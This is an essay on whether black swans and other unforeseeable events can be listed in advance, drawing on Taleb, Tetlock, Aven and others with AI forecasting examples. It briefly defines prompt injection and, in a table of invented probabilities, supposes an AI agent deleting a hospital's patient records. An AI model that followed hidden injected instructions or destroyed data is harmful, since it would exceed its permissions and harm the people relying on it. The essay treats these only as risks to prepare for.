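# Whether Unforeseeable Events Can Be Listed in Advance in AI Forecasting

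## What counts as a surprise and what it means to list one in advance

People who forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI), like people who forecast wars or markets, often also list events that they do not expect but that would matter a great deal if they happened. They call these events black swans, grey swans, wild cards or shock events. Magazines, think tanks and investment firms publish most of these lists around New Year.

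A well-known example is Politico's January 2025 article *The Incredible, World-Altering ‘Black Swan’ Events That Could Upend Life in 2025*. The editors wrote that the year would bring shocks "that no one can predict in advance", and asked fifteen futurists, scientists and foreign policy analysts to name "unpredictable, unlikely episodes that aren't yet on the radar" that would overturn American life. Two contributors wrote about AI, as heise online reported in *AI as a black swan*. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wrote about cybercrime, and the futurist Amy Webb wrote about the stock market.

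Asking contributors to list unforeseeable events looks contradictory, because if a contributor can describe an event in print, at least one person has already thought of it. A commenter on the economics blog Econbrowser wondered whether an event is still a black swan if Politico has written about it beforehand. Some compilers partly admit the problem. The investment research firm BCA Research introduced one year's list of its top five "Black Swan" risks by calling them "familiar". Such requests date back to at least January 2009, when the Carnegie Council put the same question to a panel about the year ahead in *Political Futures Jan 09 Segment 5*.

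How serious the contradiction is depends on what "unforeseeable" means, and people use that word, and the bird names, loosely.

### The vocabulary

A known unknown is a possibility that someone has thought of but whose outcome is uncertain. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous in 2002, although engineers were using it in the 1950s. One AI example is *Large GenAI cyberattack will occur in 2025* (Metaculus, 2025), a question on a website where users put probabilities on future events. It was about whether generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) would play an important causal role in a large-scale cyberattack by the end of that year. The forecast was 19%, but it came from only three forecasters, far too few to make it reliable. The attack was a known unknown because the question described it and set a deadline while the outcome was still uncertain.

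An unknown unknown is a possibility that a given person or group has not thought of. Nobody can name a current example of their own, so examples come from other people in the past. One is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or e-mail and a language model that reads the text carries them out. A security analyst in 2010 who had never imagined such a model had no estimate of the attack's probability, high or low. Whether this example qualifies is debatable, since programmers already knew that commands could be slipped into a database query.

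Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, use roulette to show that a person can have a question in mind without knowing all its possible answers. An American wheel has a pocket marked 00 and a European wheel does not. A player who knows only the European game knows that he does not know the next number, but 00 is not among the numbers he thinks possible. Faulkner and colleagues reserve "unknown unknown" for a gap in knowledge that the person does not know about. Many writers also apply the term to an unimagined answer such as 00. This wider use is more helpful for lists of surprises, because a forecaster may ask "what will be the worst AI accident of the year?" without ever having imagined the accident that happens.

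A grey swan is a rare, high-impact event that people have thought of but give little weight. Every grey swan is therefore a known unknown, but most known unknowns, such as next month's inflation rate, are too ordinary to be grey swans. Marcus's contribution to the Politico list fits this definition. In *Could 2025 see the largest cyberattack*, Marcus describes a "small but very real possibility" that 2025 would bring the worst cyberattack in history, perhaps with generative AI as a catalyst. Definitions vary a little. GARP's *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates* quotes a remark by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the essayist and former trader who popularised the black swan, that ties grey swans to extreme events that can be modelled. Lori Heinel, chief investment officer at State Street's investment arm, defines them more loosely in *Six Grey Swans that could move markets in 2026*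 as unlikely outlier scenarios that could meaningfully shape markets.

"Wild card" comes from foresight, the practice of preparing organisations for several possible futures. Three futures institutes defined it in 1992 as a development with a relatively low probability and a likely high impact. That is almost the definition of a grey swan, but planners deliberately introduce a wild card into an exercise to see how a plan copes, and they need not claim that anybody has neglected it. For 2025, the investment arm of the insurer New York Life included AI-driven breakthroughs in Brazil among the possibilities it put to investors, as IO&C reported in *The black swans that could darken skies in 2025*. The firm called these possibilities black swans, but "wild card" describes them better.

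Taleb uses the term "Black Swan" more narrowly than most people do. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, he defines it as an event that meets three conditions. It lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past points convincingly to its possibility, it has an extreme impact, and people explain it afterwards as if they could have predicted it.

COVID-19 shows how far usage of the term "black swan" has drifted. In *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Barth and Schreft (2025) found that some writers called the pandemic a black swan and others called it a grey one, while Taleb called it white, meaning a high-impact event that was certain to happen eventually. Barth and Schreft count it as black. These writers agree about what happened but disagree about what people knew beforehand and whose knowledge should count.

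### Three senses of "unforeseeable"

Someone who calls an event unforeseeable may mean that nobody could have foreseen it, that a certain group did not foresee it even if others did, or that people foresaw it but thought it too unlikely to bother with.

Risk analysts in the oil industry have a similar scheme. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), to which the risk researcher Terje Aven was a main contributor, explains it with a container of drinking water. John drinks from the container every day, and one day the liquid in it is poisonous. If he never considered the danger, he did not foresee the event, although everyone knows that such things happen. If a team of analysts listed poisonous liquids that might get into the container, but left this one out because they did not know of it, then the team did not foresee the event either, even though specialists in another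 field knew of the liquid. If the analysts instead considered the liquid but excluded it on physical grounds, and the real conditions differed from those they had assumed, then they foresaw the event and dismissed it.

The association's example of an event unknown to everyone, including the whole scientific community, is a new type of virus. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, lists the same three types: unknown unknowns, "unknown knowns" (which others know about but we do not), and events whose probability the analysts judged negligible.

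The match with the three senses is close but not perfect. It is much harder to show that an event was "impossible for anyone to foresee" than that it was "unknown to everyone". A search through old documents may suggest that nobody had thought of an event, but it can hardly show that nobody could have, had they looked harder or asked someone else. Barth and Schreft define black swans as fundamentally unknowable, yet they allow that somebody may have contemplated the event beforehand, so long as its occurrence overturned the common view of what was possible. One of their cases is the dropping of the atomic bomb in the Second World War, which the people who built the bomb had foreseen. Barth and Schreft are therefore describing events outside the common understanding of a very large group, not events that nobody could have foreseen. Taleb is more consistent. He holds that the attacks of September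 11, 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators, and that no event is a Black Swan for all observers.

Politico's request combined all three senses. Shocks "that no one can predict" are unforeseeable by anyone. Episodes not "on the radar" are those that some unnamed group, presumably the magazine's readers or the people who brief governments, has failed to notice. "Unlikely" episodes are ones that people have noticed and discounted. A contributor can honestly supply an event that Washington has overlooked or dismissed. Only the request for an event that nobody can foresee is a problem, and even that can be read more mildly. An essay in Time described "shock events" as threats that are in the realm of possibility but very hard to predict. Someone can imagine an earthquake under a particular city in detail without knowing whether it will happen this year. If "unpredictable"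 is meant in that sense, a list can include an unpredictable event without contradiction.

### The exercises that produce the lists

Four kinds of exercise turn out most of these lists, and they ask quite different things of the people who take part.

In an expert panel, the organisers choose people for their knowledge and ask each to describe an event and explain how it might come about. They often don't ask for a probability or set a resolution criterion, which is a written rule for deciding afterwards whether the event occurred. Politico's exercise was of this type, as was the one behind the Time essay. Over four years, the essay's author drew on graduate students in international relations at New York University and experts at the consultancy Wikistrat to collect political, economic and social shocks that might come by 2025. Because the question is open, a participant may bring up something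 the organisers had never heard of, but the answers are hard to judge right or wrong. Politico told its readers that the scenarios "may or may not take place", which would be true whatever happened.

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write the questions, the participants give probabilities, and the organisers later score those probabilities against what happened. The cyberattack question on Metaculus opened on January 5, 2025, and was scheduled to close on January 1, 2026 and resolve the next day. This precision makes it possible to tell good forecasters from bad ones. It also means that an event nobody has turned into a question receives no probability, however good the forecasters are.

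A written scenario has to tell a connected story. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a widely read example. Because each step must follow plausibly from the steps before it, writing a scenario brings out consequences and interactions that a list of separate items would miss. But the story as a whole has a low probability. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Most scenario writers know this and offer their scenarios as preparation. Heinel writes that the habit of stress-testing one's views is valuable even if the scenarios never occur.

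An annual prediction list has a set number of places to fill for the coming year. A list of ten has ten items whether its author can think of four good ones or forty. The forecasters who wrote for UnHerd (2026) chose five scenarios about technology and five about geopolitics. Some lists include probabilities. The Stimson Center's *Top Ten Global Risks for 2026* assigns one to each risk and states how confident its authors are in those probabilities. It discusses AI out of concern that enthusiasm for the technology has inflated asset prices. Lists also vary in what counts as a success. The UnHerd forecasters include among their correct forecasts for 2025 several that a much-discussed disaster would *not* happen, such as a devastating pandemic of H5N1 bird flu. There are now enough annual lists that some publications summarize them. Analysts at the Council of the European Union drew on 35 outlooks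 for their companion to the Council's own forward look for 2026, and they warned that no foresight exercise can cover every perspective.

The same idea can take different forms across these exercises. Marcus described a cyberattack in a short essay for Politico's panel and listed it as item 24 of his 25 AI predictions for 2025. A community on Metaculus that collects his AI forecasts contributed the question about a similar event. That question had a date and a probability of 19%, which made the panel's "black swan" an ordinary known unknown.

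### Four relations between an event and the earlier record

After an event has happened, anyone can search for it in what people wrote beforehand. For a single forecasting exercise, such as one tournament or one panel, this search has four possible outcomes.

1. *Named but given a low probability.* The exercise included the event, and the participants thought it unlikely. An attack of the kind in the Metaculus question would stand in this relation to that question. A flat denial belongs here too, as a probability of zero. Until about 1960, by the Norwegian association's account, engineers accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air, because the experiments behind that belief had used too little gas. The bird itself is a case of this kind. Faulkner and colleagues point out that Europeans had spoken of black swans since the Roman poet Juvenal, as a byword for something that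 could not exist.

2. *Named in kind but not in the form it took.* The exercise included the general category, and the event that came was a version nobody had described. A blowout is an obvious item for any risk analysis of an oil well. The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 was a blowout in which the crew misjudged pressure tests, nobody recognised from the log data that fluid was entering the well, the diverter system could not divert the gas and the cutting valve failed to seal the well. The Norwegian association doubts that anyone had treated this combination as a relevant scenario beforehand.

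3. *Named by someone but left out of the forecasting exercise.* The event appears in a paper, a speech or another group's list, and the exercise has no trace of it. The poisonous liquid that other specialists knew about is of this type.

4. *Found in no earlier record.* A reasonable search turns up no description of the event, specific or general.

The kind of surprise an event represents depends on which record of forecasts it is compared with, so one event can be several kinds at once. Forecasters in one tournament may give it a probability of 5%, while another tournament held in the same month may not include it.

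Whether an earlier text named an event "in kind" depends on how broad a kind one accepts. A warning that AI systems will cause serious harm covers almost any accident, so anyone who wants to credit its author with foresight can do so. A stricter test is whether a reader who took the warning seriously would have prepared for the event that came. An engineer who prepared for blowouts would have made many of the preparations needed for Deepwater Horizon, even without imagining that sequence of failures, but a warning of "harm from AI" gives an official nothing specific to prepare for.

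The other difficult case is an event for which no earlier record is found. People do not publish everything they think of, and some have reasons to keep quiet. The planners of the September 11 attacks, for example, had foreseen them in detail. Searches also miss records, and finding a single overlooked memo would move an event from "found in no earlier record" to "named by someone", so the classification is always open to correction. Events in this group are the best candidates for events that nobody could have foreseen, but they are only candidates, because a possibility that nobody wrote down may have been quite easy to think of.

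## Taleb's Black Swan and the dispute over forecasting

In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb makes the best-known case against trying to foresee great surprises. He mainly criticizes economists and bankers who treat a calm past as evidence of a calm future. Some of his arguments are strong objections to listing surprises in advance, while others barely apply to it.

### The turkey and the butcher

Taleb's definition has three conditions, and the one that matters most for a list is that the event lies outside regular expectations. He illustrates it with a turkey that a butcher feeds for a thousand days. Each meal gives the turkey more reason to expect another, but shortly before Thanksgiving the butcher kills it.

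The turkey could have reasoned carefully and still been surprised. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that someone who has seen the same result n times out of n, and knows nothing else, should put the chance of seeing it again next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A turkey that followed this rule would be 92% sure of its next meal after ten days and 99.9% sure after a thousand, so it would be most confident just before it was killed. It lacked the concept of Thanksgiving, and more meals would not have supplied it.

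The turkey's slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher, who planned it. This is why Taleb ties the term "Black Swan" to an observer, as he does with the September 11 attacks. *In a fowl mood* (Millett, 2010), a review of the second edition, counted this among the edition's new ideas, although the turkey and the butcher were already in the first. Calling a future event a Black Swan makes sense only if one says whose expectations it would upset. A list of possible events may contain nothing new to the specialists who wrote it and still warn readers of something they would not have expected.

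Expectations can also change what happens. Taleb argues that if people had found the attacks of September 11 reasonably conceivable the day before, airlines would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors and the attacks would not have happened. An accurate warning that people act on can therefore look like a false alarm later, so counting the items that came true will underrate an old list that included such warnings. This applies less to natural events. No warning could have stopped the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, though Taleb points out that one would have reduced the damage.

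Taleb also calls it a Black Swan when something people confidently expected does not happen. A list of dramatic events can easily miss this kind of surprise.

### Thin tails and fat tails

Taleb's statistical argument is about the size of events. Statisticians call the part of a distribution that holds the extreme values its tail. Height has a thin tail because the tallest person in a stadium adds almost nothing to the crowd's total height. Wealth has a fat tail because one billionaire in the stadium may own more than everyone else combined. In the glossary to *The Black Swan*, Taleb uses "Mediocristan" for the province of thin-tailed quantities and "Extremistan" for the province where a single observation can change the total.

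Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, calculated how large an event must be to reach a given rarity. His thin-tailed example is a bell curve measured in standard deviations. His fat-tailed example is a Pareto distribution in which the smallest possible event has size 1 and the chance of exceeding size x is 1/x^1.1. The exponent is the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail. The table gives his thresholds and the average size of the events beyond each one, which follows from his figures.

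| Chance of exceeding the threshold | Thin-tailed threshold | Average size beyond it | Fat-tailed threshold | Average size beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.28 | 1.75 | 8.1 | 89 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.32 | 2.66 | 65.7 | 723 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 3.36 | 533 | 5,870 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4,328 | 47,600 |

On the bell curve, the one-in-10,000 threshold is about three times the one-in-ten threshold, and events beyond it exceed it by only about 6% on average. In the Pareto case, the one-in-10,000 threshold is more than five hundred times the one-in-ten threshold, and events beyond it are on average eleven times its size.

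Past data therefore provide little information about the largest events in Extremistan. If an analyst has 1,000 observations, the chance that none of them is a one-in-10,000 event is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. For a thin-tailed quantity, missing such events makes almost no difference. In Taleb's fat-tailed example, however, events that rare account for about 43% of the long-run average, so a long, seemingly thorough record will usually lack the events that matter most, and nothing in it will show that they are missing.

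Statisticians have a method for such cases, extreme value theory, which uses the largest observations to estimate how the tail continues beyond them. But the estimate is sensitive to the tail index, and few observations help to estimate it. Taleb describes a circular problem in which an analyst needs data to identify the distribution, but has to know the distribution to judge how much data is enough. If it is a bell curve, for example, a few observations are enough.

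Anyone can still name a large event in advance, such as a war that kills 100 million people. But it is difficult to estimate how likely such a war is, or how much worse the next war might be than the worst on record.

### Popper's argument and its reach

Taleb also borrows a logical argument from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. In Taleb's version, anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it. His example is a Stone Age planner who has to forecast the invention of the wheel. To describe the wheel properly, the planner has to know what a wheel is, and then he can start building one.

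This argument is sound for full descriptions, and it rules out a list of future inventions with instructions for making them. But most forecasts are far less detailed. A mathematician can bet that somebody will prove a famous conjecture by 2040 without having the proof. An AI researcher can forecast the best system's score on a test next year without knowing how its developers will achieve it.

People can sometimes also foresee the effects and general kind of a discovery. In his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells described atomic bombs that destroy cities and dated the key discovery to 1933. He knew nothing of the nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Leo Szilard happened to conceive that year. Wells did not know enough to patent an invention, but a government that took him seriously could have considered the specific possibility of atomic bombs.

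Such forecasts are possible but not necessarily reliable. Ernest Rutherford, who knew as much about the atom as anyone alive, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Wilbur Wright once thought powered flight was fifty years away, but he was flying two years later.

Popper's argument is stronger when a discovery brings new concepts with it. The Stone Age planner might have listed "an easier way to move heavy loads", because he knew about heavy loads, but he could hardly have listed a traffic jam. Economists call this kind of gap unawareness, and it is a more serious obstacle to lists than lacking a blueprint for an invention. The argument does not apply to the many events on lists of surprises that need no new discovery, such as a cyberattack that uses techniques criminals already have.

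Taleb concludes more broadly that people who can't predict outliers can't predict the course of history. He is right if he means the whole course, but some important parts of it may still be predictable.

### Taleb's alternative to prediction

Taleb writes in the *Prologue* that since nobody can predict Black Swans, people should adjust to their existence. This means making sure that no bad surprise can ruin them, whatever its source, while staying in a position to profit from good ones. The simplest example is his "barbell strategy", in which an investor puts 85 to 90% of the money into the safest assets available and spreads the rest over highly speculative bets. If every bet fails, the investor loses 10 to 15% of the money, whatever the cause, but the gain from a successful bet has no fixed limit. The investor doesn't have to predict what the surprise will be, but does have to predict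 which assets are safest, and that prediction can be wrong.

Taleb states the principle more formally in the 2019 paper, where he writes that risk management is about changing the payoff (what a person gains or loses in each outcome) rather than making good forecasts. His example is a fund that earns 1 − x² on a day when prices move by x. The fund's managers forecast that the average daily move over a week will be below 1. In one week the moves are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the fund gains 2. In another they are 0 on six days and 5 on the last, and the fund loses 18. The average move is 0.71 in both weeks, so the forecast is correct both times. A limit on losses would have helped the fund far more than a better forecast of the average.

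Many precautions are less general than the barbell, and somebody has to think of a danger before taking them. Taleb himself imagines a legislator who makes airlines fit bulletproof cockpit doors just before September 11, 2001, and who gets no thanks because nobody learns what the doors prevented. The legislator had to think of hijackers, though he did not need to foresee the date or the target.

Taleb's "Mandelbrotian Gray Swan", named after the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, is an extreme event that people can take into account to some extent, such as an earthquake or a stock market crash, although nobody can calculate its properties precisely. His position is therefore compatible with a list of grey swans, but he is more worried about how people use one. The *Glossary* entry for "Black Swan blindness" covers both underestimating the role of Black Swans and, occasionally, overestimating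 a specific one. A vivid item on a list may well encourage the overestimate. Taleb uses the Maginot Line as a historical warning, because France fortified the route of the previous German invasion and Hitler's army went around it.

According to Millett, a consulting futurist, Taleb had come to accept by the book's second edition that statistical methods give reasonable projections under specified conditions, outside what he calls the Fourth Quadrant, where high uncertainty meets complex payoffs. Millett still found him too dismissive of long-term trends, which persist because laws, habits and institutions do. He also objected to Taleb ranking scenarios among the "suckers' methods", because in his experience they can reveal potential Black Swans. Tetlock, the forecasting researcher with whom Taleb later quarrelled, also has doubts about scenarios, because his experiments showed that they can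 inflate people's probability estimates.

### The exchange with Tetlock

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, runs forecasting tournaments. His research on "superforecasters", people who do unusually well in them, is the leading evidence that some forecasters are reliably better than others. Taleb praised Tetlock's early work, which showed how poorly political experts judge probabilities, and the two wrote a paper together.

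*On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) separates "binary" predictions, which have a yes-or-no outcome, from "vanilla" exposures, whose result can take many values. An election is binary, because a candidate wins or loses. A company's profit is vanilla, because a correct prediction that the company will be profitable leaves open whether it will earn one dollar or ten billion. An extract in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* applies the distinction to the First World War. A few observers saw the potential for a war among the great powers, but almost no one foresaw that it would kill twenty million people and create the conditions for a still deadlier one.

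The collaboration did not last. In 2022 Taleb and two co-authors described the superforecasting programme as a "masquerade" that used sports-like tournaments to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, answered that this had never been the aim. The US intelligence agencies that paid for the tournaments wanted analysts to give better probabilities for questions that would resolve soon. The organisers deliberately chose events that experts thought between 10% and 90% likely. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the programme's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals. (A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gives and what happens, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0, so lower is better.)

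Tetlock and colleagues argued that such skill complements Taleb's concern with catastrophe. In any alarm system, missing fewer real threats means accepting more false alarms, but a skilled forecaster needs fewer of them to catch the same share of threats. On illustrative curves based loosely on the tournament results, an ordinary forecaster who catches 84% of real threats also raises an alarm in 67% of the cases where there is no threat. For a superforecaster, the figure is 50%. Taleb wants society to tolerate more false alarms when the stakes are extreme, and better forecasters can improve this trade-off whether or not it does.

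Tetlock and colleagues' most telling point is that society needs probabilities to choose which threats to guard against, because it doesn't have the resources to guard against every disaster somebody can describe. Without probabilities, they argue, any vocal group with a frightening enough story can veto a technology, and they mention genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb and his co-authors had already allowed that some risk claims are frivolous, and had limited their precautionary advice to a class of processes that carry systemic risk. Tetlock and colleagues replied that people still have to judge which stories within that class are plausible, and that this judgment is a probability even if nobody writes down a number.

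They also conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less and less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point they stop helping. In the same month, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described forecasting tournaments as "misaligned" with the goal of useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term indicators are hard to find.

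Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, replied with a formula. Let P(K) be the probability that a loss exceeds a threshold K, and let G(K) be the expected loss from all events above K. Then

G(K) = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

A forecaster who multiplies the probability of a disaster by the loss at the threshold gets the term K × P(K). The integral adds the part of each loss that exceeds the threshold. For the one-in-1,000 event in the table above, K × P(K) accounts for about 92% of the expected loss in the thin-tailed case and about 9% in the fat-tailed one. When a distribution becomes more skewed, fewer events may pass the threshold while those that do become much larger, so a forecaster could correctly report that a disaster had become less likely even though the expected loss had risen.

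Taleb and colleagues conclude from this that being good at predicting P(K) "provides no information" about G(K). That goes too far, because the expected loss is also the probability of passing the threshold multiplied by the average size of the losses beyond it. If that average stays the same and the probability rises tenfold, so does the expected loss. Tetlock and colleagues had asked what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if he had raised his probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues asked in return what practical difference it makes to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Both questions are fair, since a tenfold change in probability is useful, while a small refinement adds little when the possible losses differ by factors of a thousand.

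The integral in Taleb's formula is also made up entirely of probabilities of passing higher thresholds. A tournament could ask about a loss of one billion dollars, then ten billion, then a hundred billion, and recover part of what a single question leaves out. Taleb had already noted that reproducing an open-ended payoff would take an infinite series of such bets. In his fat-tailed example, even questions for every threshold up to the one-in-10,000 level would still leave out almost 40% of the long-run average. The forecasts would also be least trustworthy at the highest thresholds, where nobody has a track record.

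Taleb and colleagues go further and put the tail index for pandemics and wars well below 1. If the tail had no limit, the expected loss would be infinite. The number of living people caps the loss, but Taleb treats such a remote ceiling as if it were absent. Taken literally, this assumption makes Tetlock's question about priorities harder to answer, because every threat with such a tail has an infinite expected loss, however unlikely it is.

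The two sides disagree about what the 2013 paper meant. Tetlock and colleagues say it recognised the two programmes as complementary, while Taleb and colleagues say it claimed "the exact opposite". The abstract partly supports Taleb, because it warns that hedging vanilla exposures with binary bets can be disastrous, but it contains no objection to using tournaments for questions that really are binary.

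Later evidence favours Tetlock on how far ahead experts can forecast. *False Dichotomy Alert* had defended short-range forecasts, but *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) includes a strong result for experts forecasting nuclear proliferation five years ahead. A decision-maker who acted whenever the experts' probability reached 0.3 would have caught 82% of the proliferation events, with a false-positive rate of 4%. The questions were still yes-or-no, however, so the result does not answer Taleb's objection about the size of events.

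Taleb's objection implies that a list of surprises can give an item a well-judged probability and still leave readers badly prepared. For example, "A major AI-enabled cyberattack, 19%" covers both an attack that barely qualifies as major and one a hundred times worse. Tetlock's reply matters just as much, because anyone who chooses ten items from the hundreds people could imagine is already judging which are likely enough to include.

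### Whether artificial general intelligence would be a Black Swan

People have long anticipated artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about a machine that could outdo any human intellect, companies now say openly that they are trying to build AGI, and forecasters publish dates for it. Some people who write about AI call its arrival a likely Black Swan because its date is very hard to predict, its effects could be extreme and unprecedented, and past experience would therefore be a poor guide. These reasons may all be true, but they leave out the condition about expectations.

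Faulkner and colleagues offer a more exact test than Taleb's phrase "regular expectations". They define a person's subjective space of possibilities as the outcomes that the person has imagined and regards as possible. An event meets Taleb's first condition if it was actually possible but lay outside this space, because the person either never imagined it or wrongly ruled it out. They add that an event can have an extreme impact, and attract explanations in hindsight, only once it has occurred. An event therefore can't be a Black Swan until it has happened, and a list made in advance can contain only candidates.

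By this test, an event that a contributor lists and believes could happen is not a Black Swan for him. It may be one for his readers, but not once they believe him. A list can at most make some future event less surprising.

Aven separates Black Swans into events that nobody knew of, events that others knew of but the analysts did not, and events that the analysts knew of but judged negligible. This differs slightly from the definition used by Faulkner and colleagues. Someone who gives an event a one-in-a-million chance still treats it as possible, so for Faulkner and colleagues it cannot be a Black Swan. Aven would count it as one if the person treated the chance as negligible. Faulkner and colleagues' distinction is clearer in theory, but Aven's is probably more useful in practice, because people usually fail to plan for an event whether they consider it impossible or just too unlikely.

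AGI cannot belong to the type of event that nobody knew of. For a pension fund whose managers have never considered it, its arrival would be an event that others knew about. For a researcher who has considered it and put its chance this decade at almost zero, it would be Aven's third type. For a philosopher who holds that no machine could ever think, it would also meet the stricter test of Faulkner and colleagues. For a forecaster who gives it a 20% chance by 2030, it is a known unknown, however dramatic the result.

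A better case for calling AGI a Black Swan rests on its consequences, which could surprise even people who have thought about AGI for years. A forecast of its arrival is a binary prediction, while its effects on wages, wars or science are open-ended. The observers who foresaw a European war before 1914 misjudged its scale, and someone who correctly predicts the date of AGI could be just as unprepared for its effects. Popper's argument also applies, because some effects may depend on designs and discoveries that nobody can yet describe.

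For Taleb, it can also be a Black Swan when a highly expected event does not happen. If someone is practically certain that AGI will arrive by 2035 and has staked a fortune on it, AGI not arriving by then would be a Black Swan for them.

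## Whether an event nobody has thought of can be named

An event that a contributor has listed and considers possible cannot be a Black Swan for that contributor. With unknown unknowns the contradiction is simpler, because it does not depend on how large the event is or how people explain it afterwards:

1. To put an event on a list, a person has to describe it.
2. To describe an event, a person has to have thought of it.
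3. An unknown unknown is an event that the person has not thought of.

People cannot list their own unknown unknowns, however imaginative they are, because an event stops being an unknown unknown as soon as they think of it. But this limit applies only to one person describing a particular event at a particular time. Someone else may be able to list the event, or the same person may be able to list it next year. People can also know quite a lot about events they cannot describe.

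### Knowing that something is missing

In 1965, the philosopher David Makinson pointed out that an author can believe every sentence in her book and still be almost sure that the book contains an error. If a book makes 300 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The author has good reason to expect an error, but she can't name one, because she would have corrected any error she knew about.

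A forecaster can believe that something important will happen this year that he has not considered. But he cannot name it, because he would have to consider X to claim "X will happen, and I have not considered X." Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) make the same distinction in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*. They accept that a person may know that he is unaware of some event, but find it unreasonable to say that he knows precisely which one.

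The comparison with the book is imperfect because the error is in one of 300 sentences the author has already written, which she can count and check one by one. A forecaster has no such collection of unconsidered events. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) offers a closer parallel, in which someone goes to an arts festival hoping to discover artists she has never heard of. She cannot name any of them, but she can be confident that they exist, and this may be why she buys a ticket.

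### How a list can still reach such events

The simplest way to learn of an event you haven't thought of is to ask someone else. Iceland got its first hydropower plant in 1904, when some people thought imported coal was a workable alternative. Steele and Stefánsson point out that coal's effect on the climate played no part in the decision. Scientists had already discovered that possibility, and in 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had published a calculation of how changes in carbon dioxide would alter the Earth's temperature. If the Icelanders had asked him for a list of considerations, he could have included this effect, which was an unknown unknown for them. This is a good reason to put fifteen people on a panel instead of one.

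Asking someone else works only if the organisers can find the right person. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) use Columbus as an example of someone whose range of conceivable outcomes grew. Before he sailed, he could consider sinking, turning back, losing ships or reaching India, but not finding a new continent. Millions of people already lived there, but nobody in Spain could consult them.

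A coarser description can cover an event that nobody has thought of. According to Karni and Vierø, when the French were trying to build the Panama Canal, their doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. A list of dangers that included "something we do for our patients' comfort makes them ill" would have covered the bowls even if nobody suspected them, but doctors could not have learned from it that they should empty the bowls.

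The table shows the same trade-off for three possible items about AI. The probabilities are invented, but their order is not arbitrary, because if one description implies another, the vaguer one must be at least as probable.

| Item | Invented probability for one year | Precaution it suggests to a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent deletes a hospital's patient records while clearing storage space | 0.5% | Take away the agent's permission to delete records, and keep offline copies |
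| An AI agent destroys important data at some organisation | 40% | Keep offline copies |
| AI causes serious harm | 98% | Nothing specific |

The last item is very unlikely to be wrong, but a reader who believes it has learned almost nothing.

A panel might try to cover unforeseen events with a catch-all item such as "AI causes serious harm by a route this panel did not describe". If harm does come by a route that nobody on the panel imagined, the item is correct, but the panel has predicted only that there would be a surprise, not what it would be. The item's probability also depends on the rest of the list. A panel that describes two routes leaves more routes undescribed than a panel that describes fifty, so a panel can make the item more likely to come true by describing fewer routes. Someone also has to decide afterwards which routes the panel described. If the panel listed only "cyberattack",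 a judge could say that it had described almost any attack.

Vague items can still be useful if everything they cover calls for the same response. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work can consider "some unusual road incident" without distinguishing a collision from a flock of swooping magpies, because either would make him prefer the car. Similarly, the panel's catch-all is a reason to keep backups, a reserve of money and a reliable way to switch systems off. But it doesn't help anyone choose between protecting a bank from fraud and protecting patients from bad medical advice.

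Even a mechanical procedure cannot go beyond the concepts people give it. A computer could print every combination of 20 AI systems, 20 victims and 20 kinds of accident, and nobody would have considered most of the 8,000 results individually. This is a small exception to the claim that people must think of an event before a list can describe it, but every result would still involve one of the original 20 kinds of accident.

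The other way to include an unknown unknown is to revise the list. In an example loosely based on events in Australia in the 1920s, Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who wants to release a moth to destroy an invasive cactus. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus. In Australia it did, but some other animals introduced to control pests caused trouble, and a conservationist today would add that the moth might eat native plants instead. A forecaster who revises a list every few months can make such additions before the event happens. The compiler has to date each addition, because the January version deserves no credit for an item added in June. Revision does not help with an event that happens before anybody thinks of it.

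### The 1998 result on standard models

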